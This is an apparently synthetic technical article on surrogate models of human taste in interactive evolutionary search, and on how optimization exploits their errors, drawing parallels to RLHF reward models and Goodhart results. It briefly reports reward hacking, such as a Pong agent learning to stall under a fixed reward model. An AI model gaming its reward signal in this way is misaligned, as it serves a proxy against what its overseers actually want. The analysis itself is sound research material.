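# Learned surrogate models of human selectors and their exploitation by search

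## Interactive evolution and the model that stands in for the person

Interactive evolution is evolutionary search in which a person's judgement replaces a written fitness function. It suits problems where people can recognize a good result but can't write down what makes it good, such as a picture, a melody or the tuning of a hearing aid. People get tired after judging a few hundred candidates, while a computer can keep producing them indefinitely. So since the early 1990s researchers have trained models on a person's past choices to do some of the choosing. This saves the person effort, but a search that keeps raising the model's score may arrive at candidates that the person doesn't like at all.

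In evolutionary search, a program keeps a population of candidates. Each candidate has a genotype, a coded description such as a list of numbers or a formula, from which the program builds the phenotype, the thing described. A fitness function scores the phenotypes. To produce the next generation, the program copies the genotypes of the high scorers, often mixing two parents, and makes random changes. Because high scorers are the ones that reproduce, the population moves over many generations towards whatever the fitness function rewards. Nobody has to understand why a candidate scores well, but the program needs scores for a great many candidates.

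The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first well-known interactive version for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Bullock (2006) describes a program that shows the user nine symmetrical line drawings, called biomorphs. The user picks one, the program draws nine random variants of it, and this repeats until the drawings reflect the user's taste. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that the parent appeared in the middle of the screen with eight offspring around it, though a note on the page corrects this to fourteen. He also recalls that about nine genes governed the growth of a tree shape. The user affects these genes only by choosing drawings.

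In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, replaced the fixed list of genes with evolving formulas that compute a colour from each pixel's coordinates. A mutation might change an absolute value into a cosine or wrap the whole formula in a new function. Because the formulas can grow, the set of possible images has no fixed boundary. The user sees a grid of images and picks one or two as parents. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Sims remarked that users mostly gave up trying to work out why a formula produced its image. They didn't need to know, because they judged only the picture.

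A few choices steer this process a long way. For an installation at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, Sims (*Genetic Images*, 1993) put 16 images on an arc of screens and had visitors stand in front of the ones they liked. Choosing one image out of 16 five times in a row picks out one path among more than a million.

### How many judgements a person can give

People tire of making repeated choices, which limits how long interactive evolution can run. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. Populations are also small, because the candidates have to fit on a screen or, if they are sounds, in the listener's memory. SBART, a later image-breeding program similar to Sims's, displays 20 images at a time, so a user who runs it for 20 generations sees 400 images and gives most of them no more than a glance.

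Sims put the normal population size for evolutionary search at 100 to 1,000 or more, compared with 20 to 40 in his own system. A population of 500 run for 100 generations needs 50,000 scores, which would take a person about 69 hours of unbroken judging at five seconds each. According to the University of Illinois' *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a patent on interactive genetic algorithms, even moderately sized problems need a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations, and fatigue can set in within one or two hours or sooner. Tired people also judge less consistently, which makes their later judgements less useful.

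Interactive evolution can produce a useful result before the user tires. Takagi pointed out that evolutionary search tends to improve fastest at the start, and that a person who can't tell two results apart has no use for the better one. The target is therefore an area rather than a single point, and a short run often reaches it. Design choices can also reduce the effort required of each user. Takagi reported that ratings on five or seven levels tire people less than ratings out of a hundred. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) confines the search to one class of images, such as faces or shoes, on the hypothesis that users will then spend less time on exploration. It also describes collaborative systems, in which one user continues from a promising point that another user reached. These methods make better use of limited human judgement, but a person must still look at each candidate to evaluate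 it.

The program needs a model that can stand in for the person. In 1991 Sims suggested, as future work, saving the choices from many evolutions, building a system that generalizes about what makes an image visually successful, and having it generate other images that meet the learned criteria. He expected this to be difficult. By 2001 Takagi had counted 16 papers on predicting a user's ratings. A typical system estimated a new candidate's rating from its distance to candidates the user had already rated. It scored 200 candidates this way and displayed the best 10.

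Later systems hand more of the evaluation to the model. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, describe training a model on the user's evaluations in the first generations and letting it replace the user in later ones, so the search can use a large population and many generations. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) likewise uses the trained model as the fitness function in a normal evolutionary run. A compromise is to bring the person back at intervals. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) discusses models of a designer that learn from every selection and then direct the search in the generations in between. This gives the designer less immediate control, and there is a constant risk that the model will fit the latest choices too closely or too loosely.

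### Terms

The *selector* is the person whose choices decide which candidates breed. A *surrogate* is a model that learns from the selector's past choices or ratings and evaluates new candidates in the selector's place. Some surrogates are *fitness predictors*, which give each candidate a numerical score, and others are *comparators*, which predict which of two candidates the selector prefers.

The *surrogate score* s(x) is the value that the surrogate gives to candidate x, and the *true preference* u(x) is the judgement that the selector would give on seeing x. In practice u is mostly hypothetical. The system that scored 200 candidates displayed only 10, so nobody learned what the person would have thought of the other 190. Experimenters often replace the selector with a *simulated user*, a program with a known scoring rule, so that they can compute u for every candidate. Pei and Takagi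 recommend simulated users for comparing algorithms, because real people don't give repeatable answers. They also list finding and reducing the difference between a user and the model of that user among the open research problems.

*Search pressure* is how hard the search optimizes s. One can measure it by the number of candidates scored, the number of generations, or the distance from the starting distribution. *Exploitation* happens when search reaches a candidate whose surrogate score is high because the surrogate is wrong about it. A *false optimum* is the extreme case, a maximum of s that is not a maximum of u. *Overoptimization* is a pattern over a whole run in which s keeps rising as search pressure grows, while u peaks and then falls.

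Search can exploit a surrogate without overoptimizing it. Suppose one displayed image in twenty is an anomaly that the surrogate badly overrates, and the other nineteen are better than last time. Search has exploited the surrogate, but the selector picks a different image and true preference keeps rising. True preference might also level off without falling while the surrogate's score s climbs. The extra search then wastes computing time, but leaves the selector no worse off than if it had stopped earlier.

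### Three reasons for a bad result

If a surrogate has run for fifty generations and the selector dislikes the results, exploitation is one possible explanation, but two others are at least as ordinary.

The surrogate may never have learned the selector's taste. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* describes four machine-learning methods used in designing a micromachine part. They predicted scores accurately in validation but did worse on the users' test data, because people scored so differently. The choice of inputs can also cause errors. Takagi observed that plain distance between parameter settings weights every parameter equally, although eyebrows and mouth change the impression of a face far more than hair and nose do. Search causes neither problem, since such a surrogate misjudges even ordinary candidates.

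Exploitation requires a surrogate that is right about ordinary candidates and wrong about unusual ones. For example, a selector may like spirals, and their favourites so far may all happen to have been orange. A surrogate that rewards orange will predict this person's choices fairly well as long as spirals and orange keep appearing together. Its error does no harm until evolution selects for high scores, and after a hundred generations the result may be a plain orange rectangle.

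The person's criteria may also have changed. Ray (1997), in *Aesthetic Selection*, called the criteria of people using Sims's system whimsical and held that they change with each generation of images. Sims himself distinguished users who steer towards a goal from users who follow whatever looks interesting, and the second group may never have had a fixed target for a model to learn. The University of Illinois patent lists drifting criteria among the main difficulties of interactive search. It also proposes watching for contradictions, where the user picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, though fatigue could equally cause these. A change of scale is less serious. Takagi noted that people rate a candidate relative to the others in its generation, so an image that earned a 5 early on may get a 3 among better images, even if the person's taste hasn't changed.

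Old candidates help to distinguish these cases. When training the surrogate, the experimenter can check whether it predicts the selector's choices among ordinary candidates left out of the training data. If it can't, it never learned the selector's taste. At the end of the run, the experimenter can show the selector their early favourites alongside the latest output. If the selector still likes the favourites but dislikes the new candidates, their taste has stayed the same and search has probably exploited the surrogate. If they no longer like the favourites either, their taste has probably changed.

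### The correspondence with reward models

A *reward model* learns from human judgements, usually comparisons, and another system is then optimised to increase its output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used reward models to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Neural networks learned to assign numerical rewards that predicted those picks. The agent was then trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward.

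Learning a reward function from human choices is like interactive evolution with a surrogate, except that it uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In both, a person's choices train a model, and a separate optimizer searches for what the model scores highly. Both use a model because the optimizer needs more judgments than a person can give. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to judge directly.

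Some links between interactive evolution and reward modelling are also documented. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert rank each new robot demonstration against the best one so far, fitted a utility function to the rankings, and searched for a behaviour to demonstrate next. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent result on two test problems. They related their aim to interactive optimization, in which a program searches for a good design by asking a user to rank proposals. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as this work, and they cited Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures together, among earlier uses of human preferences outside reinforcement learning. They did not describe the surrogates of interactive evolution as early reward models; that comparison is drawn in hindsight, and it fits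 the structure of the methods better than the circumstances of their use.

A surrogate usually models one person, while a reward model usually pools the judgements of several. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors for most of their experiments and suspected that inconsistency between them did some harm. Surrogates also usually have less data to learn from. An interactive session yields tens or hundreds of judgements, and Pei and Takagi warn that a neural network trained on so few will be inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games, and reward models for language models have since generally used far more. But the distinction isn't sharp, since Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons that they supplied themselves in under an hour, about as many as a determined user of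 an image breeder might manage.

Surrogates have also tended to use hand-made features, such as the settings of a few design parameters, whereas the Atari reward models used the game's recent frames. It's unclear whether this makes surrogates easier or harder for search to exploit. A surrogate with ten inputs may have fewer unusual input combinations for search to find, but those inputs also leave out most of what the selector sees.

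The most important difference is probably that the selector is usually still present. A person who sees the next screen can reject a freakish candidate at once, and the program can then *refresh* the surrogate by collecting new judgements on the candidates that search has found and retraining on them. Christiano and colleagues did much the same by gathering comparisons throughout training. When they instead trained a reward model only on comparisons made at the beginning, some behaviour turned bizarre. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless repetitive rallies. They attributed this to the agent's behaviour moving away from the clips in the early comparisons, so that the model captured only part of the true reward.

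The Pong result is a reason to worry about any surrogate that stops learning while search continues. But it is only one case, with a different optimizer, and the agent's poor play at the end doesn't show that it had played better earlier in the run. To test whether true preference falls as search continues in interactive evolution, an experiment would hold the surrogate fixed, increase search pressure, and have the selector or a simulated user judge the output at several points.

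## How a surrogate is trained on choices and used by search

A surrogate learns from choices, which contain less information than ratings. When someone picks the third of nine drawings, the program learns that they prefer it to the other eight, but not by how much, or how those eight compare with one another. Evolution needs either a score for every candidate or a way to compare any pair it draws. The active interactive genetic algorithm and The Approximate User supply the missing information in different ways, and both then run a search on the result.

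### From choices to a ranking

*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) introduced the active interactive genetic algorithm, and the University of Illinois patent describes its steps. The user sees two candidates at a time and picks one or calls a tie. The comparisons form a knockout tournament, so eight candidates need seven choices. The program records the results in a directed graph, where each point is a candidate and each arrow runs from a winner to a loser. After a tie, each candidate takes on the other's wins and losses.

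The graph gives only a partial order, because many pairs never meet. To get a full ranking, the program counts two things for each candidate v. The first count, δ(v), is the number of candidates it can reach by following arrows from v. The second, φ(v), is the number of candidates from which it can reach v. The estimated fitness is

f(v) = δ(v) − φ(v)

A candidate therefore gains a point for each other candidate it beats, directly or through a chain of results, and loses a point for each one that beats it.

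This heuristic can produce a wrong ranking even if the user never makes a mistake. Suppose that a user's true order of eight candidates runs from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). In the opening matches, 1 beats 2, 3 beats 4, 5 beats 6 and 7 beats 8. Then 1 beats 3, 5 beats 7, and 1 beats 5 in the final. Candidate 1 scores 7, as it should. But candidate 5 comes second with a score of 2, while candidate 2, the true second best, gets −1 and shares fourth place with candidate 7 because it met the winner in its opening match. A surrogate trained on this ranking starts with an error that comes from the bracket rather than the user's taste. Further rounds can correct it if they happen to include the right pairs.

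Contradictory choices form cycles in the graph, where following the arrows from a candidate leads back to it. The program breaks a cycle by deleting its oldest arrow. This makes sense if the user has changed their mind, but if the user is just tired, the program is probably deleting their most careful choice. The patent also allows other rules, such as asking the user to resolve the contradiction.

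### From a ranking to a synthetic fitness

The next step is to fit a model that can score candidates nobody has seen. The patent's name for this model is a synthetic fitness, and in the main version it is a support vector machine used for regression. In its simplest form the surrogate score is

s(x) = w·x + b

where x is the list of numbers in the genotype, w contains one weight per gene, and b is a constant. The standard way to fit it is to choose the w and b that minimize

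½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, |rᵢ − s(xᵢ)| − ε)

Here rᵢ is the value that the ranking assigns to candidate i, with higher values for better candidates. Errors smaller than ε add no penalty. The constant C sets how strongly the fit penalizes larger errors relative to large weights.

The inventors wanted a surrogate that keeps the order implied by the user's choices and also extrapolates, meaning that it makes useful predictions about candidates better than any so far. The older method, which rates a new candidate from its nearest neighbours, can fail at both. Suppose that a candidate's true value is its position on a line, and that the user has judged candidates at 40, 42 and 45. If the method averages all three, a new candidate at 41 gets about 42.3, which wrongly puts it above the one at 42. If the method uses only the single nearest neighbour, every candidate beyond 45 gets the same score, so the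 scores can't guide search any further.

A straight line with a positive slope has neither problem, because it ranks 40 below 42 however badly it estimates the actual values, and it keeps rising beyond 45. But a surrogate with many genes can rank every training candidate correctly and still have some weights wrong, in which case it extrapolates in the wrong direction. The patent therefore goes too far in treating extrapolation as a guarantee that optimizing the surrogate will give useful guesses about the user's later choices.

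The inventors used OneMax to measure how many judgements the fit needs. In this standard test problem, a candidate is a string of bits and its value is the number of ones. For strings of length l, the surrogate needed about l + 2 evaluated candidates to order everything correctly, or about 34 for a string of 32 bits. OneMax is an easy case because each bit contributes separately. If the effect of one gene depends on another, the inventors suggest in the patent using a polynomial kernel, which lets the surrogate take combinations of genes into account but also gives it more to learn. Goldberg and Llora (2009) later found, in *Enhancing Command Communication and Innovation with SAINT*, that the graph needs a minimum density of arrows for the surrogate to be accurate, and that this minimum predicts whether a given number of candidates and comparisons will be enough.

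A second algorithm then searches for high values of s. The inventors mostly used the compact genetic algorithm, which replaces the population with a list of probabilities, one per bit, all starting at 0.5. It works as follows:

1. Draw two candidates at random according to the probabilities.
2. Score both with the surrogate.
3. Wherever the two differ, move the probability by 1/n towards the winner's bit, where n plays the part of the population size.
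4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

For a linear surrogate, the highest-scoring string has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The probabilities move towards that string even if the user has never seen anything like it. In an application to synthetic speech, where the settings are continuous rather than bits, the inventors used a different optimizer to find high-scoring settings.

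The program draws new candidates from the tuned probabilities and puts them in a new tournament with an equal number of candidates the user has judged before. This mixture connects the new candidates to the existing graph and has the user judge the surrogate's proposals against earlier candidates. The program then adds the results to the graph, refits the surrogate and starts again.

### The graph in The Approximate User

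Hornby and Bongard (2012) built a similar loop, The Approximate User (TAU), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*. Their designs were drawings of three or four connected line segments, and the goal in their tests was a triangle or a square. The user sees a grid of 9, 12 or 15 designs and selects the good ones. The program draws an arrow from every selected design to every rejected one, so one round can produce many relations.

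The worked example begins with six designs, A to F, and five preferences, drawn as arrows: A beats B, A beats D, C beats D, D beats E, and D beats F. TAU assumes that preferences are transitive, so A also beats E because A beats D and D beats E. This assumption adds four preferences (A over E, A over F, C over E and C over F), for a total of nine.

Now the user sees B and C again, along with two new designs, G and H, and selects B and G. That adds four arrows, from B and G to C and H. Hornby and Bongard list G over D, E and F, and A over H, as four more relations that follow, but full transitivity gives eight. Since B now beats C, and C beats D, B also beats D, E and F, and since A beats B, A also beats C. The nine arrows so far therefore give 21 relations out of 28 possible pairs.

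This is an easy way to get more training data, but the extra relations aren't independent evidence. If the user selected B over C by accident, the graph contains that relation and four others that depend on it (A over C, and B over D, E and F), so one slip affects almost a quarter of the training set. Transitivity is also reliable only if the user applied the same criteria in both rounds. If they chose A over B for its straight lines and B over C for its size, they might not choose A over C.

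### Two surrogates from one graph

Hornby and Bongard trained two kinds of surrogate on this graph. One, the comparator, takes the features of two designs and predicts which one the user would prefer. It trains on the relations, so in the example it could learn from all 21. For a drawing with four segments, the features are the length of each segment relative to the average, the angles between segments, the angle of the first segment to the horizontal, and the average segment length. Each design therefore has nine features, and a pair has eighteen inputs. The comparator has one output for "better than" and another for "worse than", each with a degree of confidence.

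The fitness predictor takes one design and outputs a number, so each design needs a numerical target. To set these targets, the program sorts the graph into layers. It first removes every design that no other design beats, and these form the top layer. It then removes the designs that no remaining design beats to form the next layer, and repeats this until the graph is empty. Each layer gets a fitness value, and a network learns to predict that value from a design's features. In the example this gives only eight training cases, one per design.

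The table lists the layer of each of the eight designs, from 4 (top) to 0 (bottom). For comparison, it also lists the domination counts used by the active interactive genetic algorithm, computed on the same graph with all 21 relations included.

| Design | Layer value | Designs it beats | Designs that beat it | Domination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
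| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The user never compared D and H, and no chain of choices connects them. Layering puts H above D, because H has lost only to designs near the top. Domination counts put D above H, because D has beaten two designs and H has beaten none. The user expressed neither preference. The user also expressed no preference between B and G, selecting both in the same round. Both methods still rank G above B, because the user once preferred A to B and has never seen A next to G.

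A fitness predictor has to learn these accidental differences along with the real ones. The comparator gets no training examples for the seven pairs that the choices don't rank, so its output for them depends on what it learned from the other 21. This probably partly explains why the comparator did better than the fitness predictor in Hornby and Bongard's tests, though its larger training set would also help.

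Nothing in a comparator network's structure forces its outputs to be consistent, so it may rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. TAU's search can still use the comparator because it selects parents by tournaments of two, each of which needs only one comparison. But a comparator that can produce such cycles doesn't strictly have a surrogate score s(x). The nearest equivalent is the share of designs in a fixed set that x beats. If the current population is used instead, a design's share can rise or fall as the population evolves, even if the comparator's output for every pair stays the same.

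Contradictory choices affect the two surrogates differently. Hornby and Bongard expected noisy or conflicting examples to lower a network's confidence while leaving its predictions mostly accurate. That helps the comparator, which can train on both sides of a contradiction. Layering doesn't work on a cycle, because every design in the cycle loses to another and the program can't remove any of them until it has a rule for deleting arrows.

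Both surrogates are small by current standards. Each is an ensemble of three neural networks, and each network has a single hidden layer of seven units and 40% of the possible connections. Training stops after 50 passes through the data or once the error falls below 0.001. The networks start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes. Combining them can cancel some of these out, but not the mistakes that all three learned from the same choices.

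### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Hornby and Bongard (2012) credit Schmidt and Lipson's *Actively probing and modeling users in interactive coevolution* (2006) with first using a comparator to model the user in interactive evolution, and describe their own comparator as quite similar. Schmidt and Lipson evolved a population of neural networks instead of training an ensemble by backpropagation, and they chose the user's next question differently.

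Active probing came from work on physical systems. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, evolved candidate models of a hidden system alongside tests to run on it. A good test extracted new information from the system or made it behave in a desirable way. In interactive evolution, the hidden system is the person, the models are networks that predict the person's choices, and a test is a pair of designs. A pair on which the current networks disagree is informative because whichever design the person picks, some of the networks will be wrong. Active probing can need very few questions. In *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations*, Schmidt and Lipson reported modelling a user's preferences in pen-stroke drawings with fewer than ten prompts.

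TAU instead shows the user a varied set of designs that its surrogate already rates highly. It isn't obvious which approach better prevents search from exploiting the surrogate's errors. Active probing reveals more per question about the user's taste in general. Showing the top designs has the user judge the candidates that search has favoured, where an overrating would do the most damage. If all the networks share the same mistake, they won't disagree about the design that exploits it, so choosing designs only by disagreement may never show the user that design.

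### The loss used for reward models

Reward models usually learn from pairs too, but with a different training target. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each candidate has a score and that the chance of a person preferring a to b depends on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If a is ahead by 2, it is about 0.88. Training adjusts s to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

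L = −Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

over all the recorded pairs. A pair in the right order with a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and the same pair in the wrong order adds about 2.13. Christiano and colleagues used this loss for their robots and Atari agents, with the score of a clip being the sum of the rewards predicted along it.

The TAU comparator is the method most similar to a Bradley–Terry model. Both learn directly from winners and losers, without an intermediate ranking. However, a Bradley–Terry model scores a and b separately before comparing them, so it can't prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and it always has a score that search can try to increase.

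The Bradley–Terry model outputs a single number per candidate, as the fitness predictor and the synthetic fitness do, but its training target is different. Those two surrogates are fitted to numbers that a counting rule has already produced. In the table, B's domination score is 2 below A's and C's is 4 below B's. These gaps reflect only which designs happened to appear together, but the regression fits them as though they measured how strongly the user felt. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how likely the scores make the user's choices, so it sets no target for the gaps, and pairs that the user hasn't compared contribute nothing to it.

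The methods also treat inconsistent choices differently. If a user prefers a to b in three out of four comparisons, the best fit to those four choices alone is a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. The active interactive genetic algorithm would find a contradiction and delete the older choices until it disappeared. Transitivity also becomes a matter of degree. If a beats b with probability 0.75 and b beats c with probability 0.75, the gaps add up and a beats c with probability 0.9. TAU's graph would record only that a beats c, with the same certainty whether the chain between them had two arrows or ten.

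The Bradley–Terry loss makes more careful use of choices, especially noisy ones, but it can't supply information that isn't in them. If every spiral in the training pairs is orange, all these methods can end up rewarding orange. Unlike fixed targets, the Bradley–Terry loss also lets scores become arbitrarily large if the user is perfectly consistent, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can prevent this. Without such limits, the size of a surrogate score is a poor measure of how much the user would like the candidate.

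### Three uses of a surrogate in search

A program can give a surrogate more or less of the selector's job. The least ambitious use is to filter what the person sees, as in Takagi's example, where the surrogate scores 200 candidates and the program shows 10. The person still chooses every parent, so candidates they dislike don't breed, but a bad surrogate wastes space on the screen and hides candidates they would have liked.

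A program can also let the surrogate score part of the population while the person scores the rest. *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* (Machado, Cardoso and colleagues, 2014) proposed partly automating fitness assignment for evolving images, along with filters of the kind just described. In the micromachine study mentioned earlier, *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems*, a system of four simple rules predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time, which the study equates to a 51% reduction in human effort. With this approach, a candidate can breed without anyone having looked at it, so an overrated candidate can take the place of one the person liked. The person may well score its offspring a generation or two later, though, which limits the effect of the mistake.

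In the third use, the surrogate replaces the person for a whole run of evolution. Every selection depends on it, and the person sees only the final results. This use gives search the most opportunity to exploit the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate slightly overrates some candidates, search can move toward them in one generation and build on the error in later ones, because no person is there to correct it.

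The active interactive genetic algorithm and TAU both use their surrogates in this third way, but only between rounds of questions. Goldberg and Llora say the surrogate partially replaces the user's evaluations, which is accurate for the session as a whole, but within a round it replaces them completely.

For TAU it's possible to work out how much search this involves. The population is five times the size of the grid, so with 15 designs on display it has 75 members. The program evolves them for 25 generations. In each generation it picks parents by tournaments of two, creates 65% of the offspring by mutation and 35% by recombination, and uses deterministic crowding, in which a new design competes with a similar existing one, to keep the population varied. That makes

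75 × 25 = 1,875

designs evaluated between one consultation and the next, or 1,950 if the starting population counts separately. With the comparator these are designs that take part in comparisons rather than designs that receive a score, but the scale is the same. A grid of nine gives a population of 45 and 1,125 evaluations.

The surrogate therefore evaluates 125 designs for each of the 15 on the next screen, compared with 20 in Takagi's filter. This comparison understates the difference, because the filter selects once from a batch while TAU selects 25 times in a row, each time starting from the previous survivors. But most of the designs are close relatives, so the 1,875 evaluations aren't independent attempts to fool the surrogate. Crowding also slows the spread of any one family.

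The user's choices add much less new information. If the user selects three designs out of 15, the program gains at most 3 × 12 = 36 direct relations, plus any implied by transitivity. It then retrains three small networks on the enlarged graph and uses them to evaluate another 1,875 designs before showing the user any more.

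## Why search can find a surrogate's errors

A surrogate trained on only a few dozen choices is bound to be wrong about many of the 1,875 designs that TAU evaluates with it. Some kinds of error only slow the search down, while others lead it to candidates the selector dislikes, so more search doesn't necessarily make the results worse.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the surrogate score s is the true preference u plus a random error e, where u and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which averages about 3.55. Since u and e vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, so the winner's true preference averages only about 1.77.

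The winner's true preference is far below its score, but still far above that of a random candidate, which averages 0. More search raises it further. The best of 10,000 candidates has an average score of 5.45 and an average true preference of 2.72. Larger errors slow this improvement but don't reverse it. If the errors are three times as large, the best of 100 candidates has an average score of 7.93 and an average true preference of 0.79.

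An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A correlation between error and true preference is also not enough to make true preference rise and then fall as the score increases. If the two are jointly normal, expected true preference is a linear function of the score, so it either rises throughout or falls throughout. For true preference to rise and then fall, the errors must have some other pattern.

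### A straight line fitted to a curved preference

Let the true preference for a design with a single gene x be

u(x) = 2x − x²

This might describe someone who likes some curvature in a chair leg but not too much. The best value is x = 1. The selector has judged only two designs, scoring x = 0 at 0 and x = 0.5 at 0.75, and both scores are exact. A straight line through these two points gives the surrogate s(x) = 1.5x.

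| x | Surrogate score | True preference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −3 | 7.5 |

Search keeps raising x because the surrogate score rises with it. The design improves for the selector until x = 1, then gets worse, and by x = 2 it is no better than the worse of the two original designs. If the encoding allows values from 0 to 3, search ends at x = 3, where the surrogate score is highest. This is a false optimum because true preference is highest at x = 1. If x has no upper limit, the surrogate score has no maximum, and the design gets worse for as long as the search runs.

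Testing the surrogate on ordinary candidates wouldn't reveal the problem, because between 0 and 0.5 its error never exceeds 0.07 and it ranks every pair of designs correctly. A comparator trained on choices in this range would also learn that more curvature is better. More data from the same range wouldn't help, because the best-fitting line through a thousand judgements spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has the same slope of 1.5. Fixing the error requires either a judgement of a design beyond the peak or a nonlinear model.

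The damage comes from an error that grows in the direction search moves. If the surrogate had underrated the designs beyond x = 0.5, search would have stayed where it was. The selector would have missed an improvement but lost nothing they already had.

### Rare but very large errors

Errors can also cause a fall even if they don't grow steadily in any direction. In a variant of the noisy-score example, one candidate in a thousand is an anomaly that the surrogate overrates by a further 10 points. Anomalies are as good as other candidates on average. The table shows the expected results for the highest-scoring candidate.

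| Candidates drawn | Score without anomalies | True preference without anomalies | Score with anomalies | True preference with anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

With 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that an anomaly is present and wins. With 1,000, the chance is 63%, and true preference falls even though the score has almost doubled. True preference recovers slightly at 10,000 because there are then about ten anomalies, and search picks the best-scoring one. This recovery is possible only because every anomaly has the same extra error. If the errors varied widely, search would mostly pick the anomalies with the largest errors.

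A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. A surrogate's score is the sum of true preference and error, so if the errors have a heavier tail than true preference, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results for errors that are independent of true preference, under some technical conditions. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true preference, then as the required score rises, the average true preference of the candidates that reach it returns to the average of all candidates, and the selector gains nothing from the search. If the errors have a light enough tail and true preference has no upper bound, the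 average true preference of those candidates instead rises without limit.

The goal can peak before it reaches that limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) took a goal with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added different types of error to it. With exponential errors, selecting for a higher score improved the goal up to a point and then had no further effect. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, the goal improved and then fell sharply back to its average without selection.

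El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for how selective a search can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the goal before selection, the search should select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. A correlation of 0.99 would allow it to select the top 14%. TAU displays 15 designs for every 1,875 it evaluates, or 0.8%, which would require a correlation of about 0.99997. People aren't consistent enough for any surrogate of their taste to reach that. But the rule is much too strict for many kinds of error. Independent normal errors never make the goal fall as selection tightens. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal also had a heavy tail, the harm began at about one candidate in four million, while the rule suggests one in 256.

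### Errors that depend on the quality of the candidate

The guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of true preference, which a surrogate's errors are unlikely to be. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true preference is standard normal. The surrogate is exactly right about candidates whose true preference is outside the range −1 to 1, and has normal errors with variance 4 for those inside it. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true preference. Even so, a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error than from an excellent one.

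Kwa and colleagues state that true preference then tends to 0. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre candidates with true preference closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. Their point still holds, since true preference does not rise without limit, as it could if the errors were independent.

The results are worse if bad candidates tend to have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed such a case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, with a goal that can't go below 0. As the required score m rises, the expected goal shrinks towards 0 in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter if b is 3, and to an eighth if b is 4. The expected goal falls faster with lighter tails in this example, so light tails alone don't show that a surrogate is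 safe to search.

Dependence between error and true value may also matter more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models for language and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect that dependence explains the overoptimization that earlier experiments found in other reward models, though they don't rule out heavy tails.

Errors of different sizes for good and bad candidates can be enough, even if all the scores are normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied language models that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. Suppose that correct answers have the higher mean score but incorrect answers have the larger spread. With few answers, the higher mean usually wins. With many, the highest score is increasingly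 likely to belong to an incorrect answer, because the larger spread produces more extreme scores. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

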